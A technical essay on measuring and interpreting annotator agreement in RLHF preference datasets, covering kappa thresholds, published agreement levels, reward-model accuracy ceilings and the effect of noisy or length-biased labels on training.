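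Another objection is that statistical models can account for unreliable labels, for example by estimating how noisy each annotator is. The researchers reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, even if both look equally noisy. They add that the errors lean towards permissiveness, though this point depends on the doubtful measure. They accept that random noise averages out over many labels, but argue that a shared reaction to the wording does not.

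As for cost, they think a small set of repeated items is enough to be useful. They leave open whether preference data will matter less in future, but note that developers still rely on it for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in RLHF data or how much they harm the resulting models.

They found that annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in measured inconsistency. Whatever the true rate is, a team probably can't screen for consistent annotators by background.

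### Differing weights or guesses

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports some of the lowest agreement on preference comparisons in recent work. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories by language models. For each pair, they chose which story was stronger on authenticity, emotion, empathy, engagement and narrative complexity, and which they preferred overall, with no option to declare a tie. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.07 across the six questions. For overall preference, alpha was 0.04, and two annotators chose the same story 51.9% of the time.

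The researchers think the annotators disagreed because they weighed the criteria differently. For each annotator, they fitted a model that predicted overall preference from the five criteria. Some annotators relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while others weighed the criteria more evenly. For six of the seven, overall preference also agreed well with their choice on at least one criterion (kappa from 0.47 to 0.83), which the researchers say random answers would not produce.

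But the annotators barely agreed on the individual criteria either, with alphas from 0.02 for narrative complexity to 0.19 for empathy. If differing weights were the main cause, they should have agreed on the criteria and disagreed only about the overall winner. A simpler explanation for the match between each person's answers could be that readers picked a story on a whim and then favored it on most criteria.

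The evidence that annotators paid attention is mixed. Most took several minutes per pair, and many of their comments refer to specific features of the stories. But one annotator took a median of 108 seconds to read about 1,000 words and answer six questions. The researchers kept this person's votes because the person was trained in fast reading. They also point out that all seven annotators agreed on three pairs, whereas about one pair in 60 would be unanimous if everyone tossed coins.

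Firmer evidence of taste comes from how often each annotator preferred stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. One annotator chose these stories 80% of the time and another 37%. Someone guessing on 60 pairs would almost never reach 80%, so at least the first annotator consistently liked something about them. For the rest of the disagreement, we can't distinguish close pairs from guesses, because nobody in the study read the same story twice.

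### A diagnostic routine

A team can start by counting how many disagreements in its existing votes are reversals, where two annotators chose opposite answers, and how many are cases where one called a tie and the other chose an answer. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers with an alpha of 0.47, and 63% of their disagreements involved a tie. Where both annotators picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Dropping ties raises kappa, as explained earlier, but the breakdown still suggests these annotators differed more about when to call a tie than about which answer was better.

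The next step is to measure self-consistency by showing annotators some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session, so that each person has 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to estimate self-consistency for the whole project, but not to measure each annotator's precisely. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%. The repeats should be a random sample of all pairs, because a sample of disputed pairs would make everyone look less consistent than they are.

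Half the repeated comparisons should swap the positions of the two responses. An annotator who always clicks on the left response will match their earlier choice every time the order stays the same and never when it changes, so the team should report separate match rates for same-order and swapped repeats.

Planting pairs in which one answer is known to be better can show whether annotators are paying attention. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), annotators choosing between research proposals had an alpha of 0.24, but they spotted 11 of 12 deliberately naive proposals. Twelve is a small sample, but inattention probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Pairs of identical responses also test attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave such pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments.

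To test whether annotators catch subtle errors and not just obvious ones, a team can take two good responses, insert a wrong fact into one without making it less fluent, and see who notices. The team can then point out the error to annotators who chose the flawed response and ask them to choose again. If they still prefer it, they care more about something else than about the error, so missing the error does not explain their first choice.

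Asking annotators for their reasons helps to show whether they disagree because their tastes differ, because they weigh criteria differently, or because the prompt is unclear. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to give the same label when classifying whether one sentence follows from another. A team can check whether this also holds for preference comparisons. It can also ask annotators to judge a sample of pairs separately on accuracy, tone and other criteria.

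People's stated reasons are not always the reasons for their choice, though. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between chatbot responses and then justify each choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some defended the rejected response by citing details found only in it. The page showed just one response, so poor memory for unfamiliar text may explain much of this result, which does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Still, a team should treat stated reasons as hypotheses. If annotators blame an unclear prompt, the team can test that explanation by clarifying the prompt and collecting new votes.

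Finally, the team should compare agreement across topics and groups of people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, which may be because taste matters more where fewer claims can be checked. The team should also test whether two members of the same group agree more often than two people from different groups. It should define the groups by something other than the votes it is testing, such as region, expertise or choices on a separate set of pairs, because grouping people by the votes being tested will produce apparent groups even if the votes are random.

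| Result | Likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Annotators fail obvious planted pairs | Inattention |
| They pass obvious plants but miss subtle errors, and change their vote when shown them | Missed errors |
| They pass the plants, but their repeats match little more than half the time | No stable preference, or very close pairs |
| Repeats match only when the order stays the same | A habit of choosing one side |
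| Repeats match, and each person favours the same features across many pairs | Differing taste |
| Repeats match, and people agree on each criterion but not on the winner | Differing weights on criteria |
| Reasons refer to different readings of the prompt, and agreement rises once it is clear | An unclear prompt |
| Agreement is higher within groups than between them | Taste, or a criterion that the groups interpret differently |

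The third result needs one more check, because even a consistent annotator will waver when two responses are equally good. If most annotators waver on the same pairs, the responses in those pairs are probably close in quality. If one person wavers on pairs that nearly everyone else decides the same way, the inconsistency comes from that person's judgments.

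## Standard agreement bands and the levels that preference datasets reach

To judge whether a kappa of 0.43 is good, people usually look it up on one of two published scales, but both scales come from work unrelated to preferences.

### Where the bands come from

The best-known scale is a table in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The last two columns below translate its bands for a preference comparison with two labels, no ties and randomly assigned sides. The final column also assumes that every pair is equally close.

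| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Raw agreement | Annotators who favour the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% | – |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% | 50–72% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% | 73–82% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% | 82–89% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% | 89–95% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% | 95–100% |

Landis and Koch were presenting a general statistical method and added the labels to keep their wording consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist from Winnipeg and another from New Orleans reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients. The neurologists sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

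The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients (kappa 0.208) and 48% of the New Orleans patients (kappa 0.297). Both rates would be below chance in a two-way comparison, but with four classes, chance agreement was only 28% and 26%.

Landis and Koch then relaxed the definition of agreement in steps. When they counted any two neighbouring classes as a match, the kappas rose to 0.596 and 0.789. Agreement on the New Orleans diagnoses therefore rose from "fair" to "substantial", although the neurologists' diagnoses had not changed. The labels helped describe this rise, but Landis and Koch did not propose any of them as a minimum for usable data.

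The other scale, from alpha's inventor Klaus Krippendorff, does set minimums. It was meant for content analysis, in which trained coders sort material such as newspaper articles into categories. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes the usual version from 2004, in which an alpha of at least 0.800 is customary and 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable.

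Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff. Content analysts often test whether two hand-coded variables are correlated, and he observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. The cut-off was meant to protect conclusions about these correlations.

Krippendorff let the minimum acceptable alpha vary by study. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff's *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger's chances, from sure loser to likely winner, though not every observer rated every article. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% probability that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% probability that it was below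 0.80. They wrote that the data would be in serious trouble if the research problem required an alpha of 0.80, but that the risk would be low if it required 0.70. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of coding software, likewise gives sample sizes for minimums of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

### What labelling companies recommend

Guides to buying preference data now give similar thresholds. OpenTrain AI's *Sourcing RLHF Preference Data That Works* (2025) recommends a kappa above 0.6 for subjective tasks such as judging helpfulness, and above 0.75 for more objective ones such as judging code correctness. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data* warns that a kappa or alpha below roughly 0.6 means annotators interpreted the task differently, and a model trained on their labels will learn noise.

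Both companies sell labelling services or software, and neither guide cites a study that supports 0.6 for preferences. Label Studio calls 0.6 a widely cited threshold in agreement research. The threshold may come from Landis and Koch, whose "substantial" band begins at 0.6.

The guides' other advice is hard to reconcile with the target. OpenTrain AI suggests that at least seven or eight of ten qualified annotators should agree on which response in a pair is better. If 70% of the pool favours the same response on every pair, kappa is 0.16, and at 80% it is 0.36. Kappa reaches 0.6 when about 89% favour the same response.

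OpenTrain AI also wants at least 30% to 40% of pairs to require real deliberation, because a reward model learns the most from close calls. Suppose that 35% of pairs are close calls on which 65% of annotators favour the same response. Kappa on those pairs is 0.09, so to reach 0.60 overall it has to average 0.87 on the rest, which means annotators agree with each other on 94% of them. The same guide says that 95% agreement, reached in under 15 seconds per pair, is a sign that the task is too easy.

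Label Studio has the same difficulty. It tells buyers to look for pairs that are close in quality, since a model already handles the obvious ones, but close pairs bring kappa below 0.6. Both guides also warn against seeking high agreement for its own sake, which is better advice than a single threshold. Label Studio prefers moderate agreement on well-designed criteria to high agreement on poor ones, and OpenTrain AI advises tracking agreement separately for easy and hard pairs.

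### Why the bands do not transfer

Teams often choose close pairs on purpose, which lowers kappa however careful the annotators are. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. The researchers generated several reports for each query, removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and kept the best two. They explained that pairs with an obvious winner are less useful for training.

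Preference instructions may also leave room for taste, which would be a fault in content analysis. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, writes that reliable data should leave no ambiguity about what each data point means. With perfect replicability, an analyst could use the coding instructions in reverse to work out from a code what the coder saw. A preference label doesn't allow that, because it records which response the annotator preferred but not why.

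Under the deep-research guidelines, annotators considered whether each report met the information need and how useful, complete and coherent it was. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted to capture how people trade these qualities off, although they did supply an order of priority for cases where the qualities conflicted. Two careful experts could therefore follow the guidelines and choose different reports.

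Krippendorff also argues that a study needs enough coders to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand its results. For a chatbot with a wide range of users, a more varied pool of annotators might represent those users better but have a lower kappa, which would look like lower quality under a fixed minimum.

Using the bands also assumes that kappa values are comparable across studies. Hayes and Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 took the order of the four ratings into account, so neighbouring ratings counted as a small disagreement. Treating the same ratings as unordered categories would have given an alpha of 0.48, well under Krippendorff's lowest limit. With preference data, the result also depends on how the analyst handles ties. In the earlier 200-pair example, the same opinions gave kappas from 0.31 ("fair") to 0.46 ("moderate").

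Finally, a reward model uses labels differently from a content analyst. Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test how disagreement affects machine learning. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one of five correct labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, separately against the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

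When the simulated coders made random errors, the network was robust to much of the noise, even at very low kappa. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. This inflated its test scores, because the test labels had the same bias. The inflation appeared below a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong, but it could appear even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

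Those values come from a simple simulation with one feature, so they aren't suitable thresholds for reward models. The distinction between random and patterned disagreement applies more generally, and kappa doesn't capture it. In preference data, a habit of choosing the longer response is one such pattern. If many annotators share the habit, it also raises kappa, a risk Label Studio mentions too.

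### The case for a fixed bar

A fixed threshold is simple, and people outside a project can understand it without learning how the project worked. AgreeStat, which publishes books on agreement statistics, reports that researchers with long experience of kappa have found Landis and Koch's scale useful. Shared conventions also discourage researchers from leaving out agreement figures, because omissions are easier to notice when everyone has to report a coefficient and compare it with the same number. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, examined 200 published content analyses and found little consistency in how researchers reported agreement.

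The strongest argument for a fixed threshold is that it is hard to lower after seeing the results. A team that has already paid for its labels has an incentive to decide that a kappa of 0.35 is fine for such a subjective task. Subjectivity, close pairs and differing tastes do lower kappa, but a team can also blame them for disagreement caused by vague guidelines or careless work. If the team sets the threshold in advance, it at least has to explain why its labels fell short.

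The deep-research team computed Fleiss' kappa for each batch of labels and reviewed any batch below 0.4. This was a sensible use of a threshold, because a low kappa prompted an investigation and was not taken as proof that the data was bad. But the threshold was harder to meet for some topics than for others. Kappa was 0.348 for reports on the arts and 0.503 for reports on law. If each batch contained 100 pairs from a single topic, about 78% of arts batches would fall below 0.4, compared with about 5% of law batches, even with annotators working exactly as well as they did overall.

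Committing to a threshold in advance has the same benefit whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.8. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Two projects that meet the same threshold are also less comparable than they look, because they can have different tie rules and very different pairs. A fixed threshold is most informative when one team applies it repeatedly to the same task, with the same mix of pairs and the same calculation.

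### Levels that published datasets reach

The deep-research dataset is among the best documented. The team recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree and gave each 20 practice pairs. Only those who matched the researchers' answers on at least 80% of the pairs went on to annotate the dataset. The team instructed them to read both reports in full and encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

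Annotators had to pick a winner because the researchers had found in pilot studies that a tie option concentrated votes on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. They were unanimous on 57.8%, and raw agreement was 71.4%. (Unanimity on 57.8% would imply raw agreement of 71.9%, slightly above the published figure.) Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% interval from 0.412 to 0.444. Kappa was below 0.6 even for law, the topic with the highest agreement.

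The 0.428 may be somewhat inflated. Besides reviewing weak batches, the team flagged pairs for new labels when annotators reported low confidence, and sent pairs that failed an audit to different annotators. The team does not state whether it computed agreement before or after these steps.

The table below puts this dataset beside other comparisons of text from 2025 and 2026 that appeared earlier, in order of agreement.

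| What annotators compared | Source | Annotators | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs of short stories, overall preference | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 7 students | Not allowed | Alpha 0.04 |
| Translations, simple choice | Song and colleagues | 3 professional translators | Kept as a label | Alpha 0.24 |
| About 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 per pair | Kept as a label | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
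| Professional work (GDPval) | Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts from each occupation | Half credit against a win | Kappa at most 0.42, estimated from 70.8% raw |
| 720 pairs of chatbot responses | Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2 per pair, from 33 graduate students | Kept as a label | Weighted kappa 0.43 |
| 5,651 pairs of research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 3 per pair, from 16 experts | Not allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
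| 120 pairs of answers | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 5 | Allowed | Alpha 0.47 |
| 100 pairs, judged on four set criteria | *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 3 | Two tie labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

Seven of the eight studies fall below 0.5, and six of those seven lie between 0.24 and 0.47. In the only study above 0.6, annotators had set criteria and used four labels, which tends to lower chance agreement. A buyer who required at least 0.6 would have rejected MultiPref, GDPval and the deep-research dataset.

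Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates from about 63% to 77%. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. If chance agreement was 50%, those two figures correspond to kappas of 0.45 and 0.55. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, for a kappa of roughly 0.26 on the same assumption. That figure compares two groups with different backgrounds, so agreement within either group could have been higher.

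Raw agreement was between 70% and 73% in the summarisation project, in InstructGPT's training data, in GDPval and in the deep-research dataset. The projects differed in their tie rules, their annotators and how they selected pairs, and InstructGPT's second group had higher agreement, so this range is not good evidence of a natural limit on how far people agree about quality. It is reasonable only as a first guess for a new project that asks an open question about similar responses.

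The table supports only a rough range. Its rows are examples, not a random sample of preference datasets, and teams that find low agreement have less reason to publish it. The coefficients also differ, since weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement and the deep-research figure does not. A gap of 0.05 between two rows could easily come from the tie rule or, in the smaller studies, from chance. Above all, the range describes the agreement projects have reached, not the agreement a reward model needs. A kappa of 0.43 is ordinary for this kind of data, but a dataset with that kappa can still be poor.

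Agreement can also fall in this range when annotators label items one at a time instead of comparing them. In *Surfacing the Unsaid*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 300 passages of Chinese text. Alpha was 0.52 for the speaker's stance, 0.34 for intent and 0.31 for emotion. They note that a fixed threshold can be too rigid for subjective tasks and cite an alternative proposed by Wong and colleagues.

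### Figures computed after filtering

Some published figures are much higher because teams removed disagreements before calculating them. The filtering in *HelpSteer2*, described earlier, raised weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, or from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the individual annotators' scores and found a weighted kappa of only 0.39, or "fair", although that figure measures agreement on the difference between two responses rather than on the score of one.

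Keeping only the votes that agree most can produce perfect agreement even when annotators choose at random. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between A and B. At least three of the five votes will always match, so a team that keeps the three most similar votes will report 100% agreement on every pair. Kappa will be 1, although the labels contain no information about the responses. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, where three votes need not match, but keeping the most similar votes still inflates agreement.

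Removing disputed pairs has a similar result. If the deep-research team dropped every pair on which its three experts split, it would lose 42% of the data and its kappa would rise from 0.43 to 1.00. If three annotators labeled pairs by tossing coins, the same filter would keep a quarter of the pairs and also give a kappa of 1.00. The larger share of unanimous votes shows that the remaining deep-research pairs would still be better than the coin tosses, but the filtered kappa would be the same for both.

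A subtler version is to calculate agreement only on items where annotators agreed on another label. When Zheng and colleagues kept only passages that the experts had labeled with the same stance, average kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.79 for intent and from 0.34 to 0.67 for emotion. They take this as a sign that disagreement about stance explains much of the disagreement about intent and emotion. They may be right, but passages on which experts agree about stance are probably easier in other ways too.

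Filtering before training can still be sensible, for example to remove annotators who failed checks unrelated to how often they agreed with their colleagues. The kappa calculated after filtering describes the labels that remain. To compare the annotators' agreement with another project's, or with the table above, a team needs the kappa from before filtering and the share of votes and pairs it removed.

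## What a level of agreement means for the reward model

For preference comparisons with two labels, the rate at which annotators agree is the lowest value that the limit on a reward model's accuracy can take. If two people agree on 71% of pairs, the best possible reward model would match people's choices at least 71% of the time. Many people instead treat agreement as the limit itself, so that no reward model could do better than 71%. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) takes this view in its main hypothesis, which is that agreement "approximates an upper bound" for a classifier.

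### How accurate a perfect reward model can be

Suppose 75% of annotators favour response A. Two random annotators agree 62.5% of the time, but a reward model that always favours A agrees with a random annotator 75% of the time. The model's rate is higher because it always takes the majority view, while either of the two annotators may hold the minority view. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a system can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, and notes that many real systems had already done so.

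Kappa gives exact limits if annotators can't declare ties and a coin flip decides which response counts as the first. Let m be the margin 2p − 1 for each pair, where p is the choice probability. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, so:

accuracy on one fresh vote = (1 + average of |m|) / 2

kappa = average of m²

No margin exceeds 1, so m² is never larger than |m|, and the average of |m| is at least kappa. The variance of |m| can't be negative, so the square of its average is at most the average of m², and the average of |m| is at most the square root of kappa. Therefore:

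(1 + kappa) / 2 ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √kappa) / 2

| Kappa | Lowest possible ceiling (raw agreement) | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 72% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 95% |

For a given level of agreement, the ceiling is lowest when annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when every pair is equally close. In the earlier mixed set of pairs, kappa is 0.424 before rounding, so the limits are 71% and 83%. The actual ceiling is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 78%. The deep-research dataset has raw agreement of 71.4%, so its ceiling could be as high as 83%. A reward model that scored 77% on that dataset would score above human agreement without judging reports any better than the experts.

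These limits apply to a predictor that isn't given the annotator's identity. If annotators have stable but different tastes, a model that is given it can exceed them. The limits also assume that each test label is a single vote. If the test labels in the mixed set were majorities of three votes, the limit would rise from 78% to 83%, so accuracy figures from test sets with different numbers of votes per label aren't comparable.

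### How published papers estimate the ceiling

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates a ceiling for an automatic evaluator of travel plans. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, and two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. The paper assumes that every expert picks the correct one of three labels with the same probability, r, and otherwise picks either wrong label equally often. Agreement is then r² + (1 − r)²/2, which equals 0.717 when r is 0.839. The paper calls this 83.9% the human reliability ceiling.

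Assuming that every pair is equally hard gives the highest ceiling compatible with the observed agreement. If some pairs are much harder than others, the ceiling could be as low as 71.7%.

Qu and colleagues also seem to correct for noise twice. Their evaluator matched the experts' majority labels 60.3% of the time. They converted this to 68.9%, an estimate of how often it would match error-free labels, and then divided by 83.9% to conclude that it reached 82.1% of the ceiling. But the ceiling for matching error-free labels is 100%. Dividing the original 60.3% by 83.9% would give 72%, and even that is too high, because majority labels are easier to predict than single votes.

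Another approach is to estimate each item's choice probability from its votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how unreliable this is with few annotators. In an emotion dataset averaging 3.4 annotators per text, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of how much of one classifier's error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

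Treating the vote shares of a few annotators as choice probabilities makes the ceiling look too high, for the same reason it inflates kappa. Inoshita avoids this by estimating the ceiling from one group of annotators and testing predictions on another.

A preference project with four votes per pair can do something similar by checking how often the majority of three votes matches the fourth. In the mixed set, they would match 75% of the time, which is below the true ceiling of 78% because a majority of three sometimes picks the less popular response. Using 75% as the lower limit and keeping the upper limit from kappa would narrow the range for the ceiling from 71–83% to 75–83%.

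### What extra votes on the same pair buy

A majority vote makes each label more reliable. If p is 0.75, all three annotators pick the more popular response with probability 0.75³ = 0.42, and exactly two pick it with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42, so a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. The gain is much smaller for a close pair, where p is near 0.5. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) likewise reports that, for image labels with simulated errors, majority voting reduced errors substantially when the individual error rate was small.

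The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several votes:

reliability of k votes = k × kappa / (1 + (k − 1) × kappa)

| Votes per pair | Majority picks the more popular response (p = 0.75) | Same, p = 0.55 | Reliability of the vote share (single-vote kappa 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 84% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 0.77 |

The last column gives the expected correlation between the vote shares of two separate panels of that size. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues for reporting this kind of figure when a dataset contains aggregated labels. A team should still report the single-vote kappa beside it, because individual annotators agree much less on a task that needs three votes to reach 0.67 than on one that reaches it with a single vote.

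The formula applies to vote shares, and reducing them to a majority label loses some of their reliability. In the mixed set, vote shares from three votes have a reliability of 0.69, but the kappa between the majority labels of two three-vote panels would be only 0.58.

### More votes or more pairs

A team that can afford 30,000 votes could label 10,000 pairs three times each or 30,000 pairs once. Labeling more pairs gives a more precise estimate of a simple average, such as how often annotators prefer the longer response, because votes on the same pair are correlated. If that average is near 50% and kappa is 0.40, three votes on each of 10,000 pairs give the same precision as 30,000 / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or about 16,700, single votes on different pairs. The loss is smaller when kappa is lower, because votes on the same pair are then less correlated.

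*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concluded that, for classification, when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few repeatedly, provided that the annotators' quality is above a threshold. Preference data seems to usually have one vote per pair. To simulate typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) sampled one of MultiPref's four votes per pair for training.

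More pairs don't always help, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an initial set gave almost no improvement, while 290,000 pairs selected by human and AI checks were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and each annotated pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. So checking labels can be worth more than collecting additional ones, but these checks involved much more than asking two more people to vote.

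*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument about comparisons in which the annotator picks the best of several responses. It favors offering more candidates, and so putting more effort into each choice, when human labels are scarce, and collecting more choices when labels are cheap.

A team can also spend the budget on different pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), models learned more from pairs with a small predicted gap in score, but the labels were simulated and the study did not account for the extra effort people need to judge close pairs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the 10% of prompts on which predicted preferences between responses varied most. Training on only the human labels for these prompts produced a better model than training on the full dataset.

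None of these studies compares reward models trained on the same total number of human preference votes, with one vote each on many pairs or several votes each on fewer pairs. Without that comparison, the best guess is to collect single votes on most training pairs and repeated votes on a random sample to measure agreement.

### What happens when researchers add random errors

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels show how much disagreement a reward model can tolerate in its training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on the altered data, used each one to pick the best of 20 responses from a language model, and had GPT-5 compare that choice with the language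 model's ordinary output. A win rate of 50% would mean that the reward model's choices were no better than the ordinary output.

| Reward model and dataset | Standard loss, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
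| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

Flipping this many labels lowers kappa sharply. If each vote flips independently with probability f, every margin is multiplied by 1 − 2f, and kappa by the square of that. Flipping 20% of votes leaves 36% of the original kappa, and flipping 40% leaves 4%. The original HH labels were already noisy. If their kappa was around 0.26, as estimated earlier, the flips would have reduced it to about 0.09 and 0.01. Yet the Llama reward model lost less than two points with 20% of labels flipped, and still made useful choices with 40% flipped.

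Random errors are tolerable because they shrink preferences without reversing them. Wang and colleagues show that the best reward model for the flipped data predicts this probability:

learned probability = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

If the probability p that an annotator prefers one response over another is 0.90, randomly flipping 20% of votes lowers p to 0.74 and shrinks the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses from 2.2 to 1.0. The preferred response still scores higher. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that ranking responses in the right order is enough for training to improve the language model.

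The weaker signal requires more data. The number of votes needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to the margin's square, so 20% flips require about 2.8 times as many votes and 40% flips require 25 times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical result that, with independent errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, the same law relates the amount of optimisation to performance and only the constants change.

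Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels barely affected reward models' accuracy up to a point, though it did change their confidence. In *PrefMoE* (2026), which tested simulated control tasks such as locomotion, raising the share of flipped labels by 30 percentage points left one method with 74% of its original performance and another with 88%.

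Wang and colleagues' corrected loss improves on the standard loss at every noise level. The standard loss gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the reward model's ranking, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. The corrected loss gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts the reward model strongly enough. But its derivation assumes that every pair has one truly preferred response and that any contrary vote is an error. If a quarter of annotators sincerely prefer the other response, the correction can treat their votes as noise and make the reward model too confident in the majority's choice.

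Many claims about how noisy preference data is make the same assumption. Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of up to nearly 50% for public datasets. In the mixed set, 22% of votes go against the more popular response, so it would count as noisy by this standard even though every annotator is careful.

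### Shared errors do more damage

Real errors often follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random flips with flips based on response length that taught the model to prefer shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the HH data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They also tested Dr.DPO, an existing variant designed for noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference looks unstable during training. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the preferred response in test pairs.

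| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

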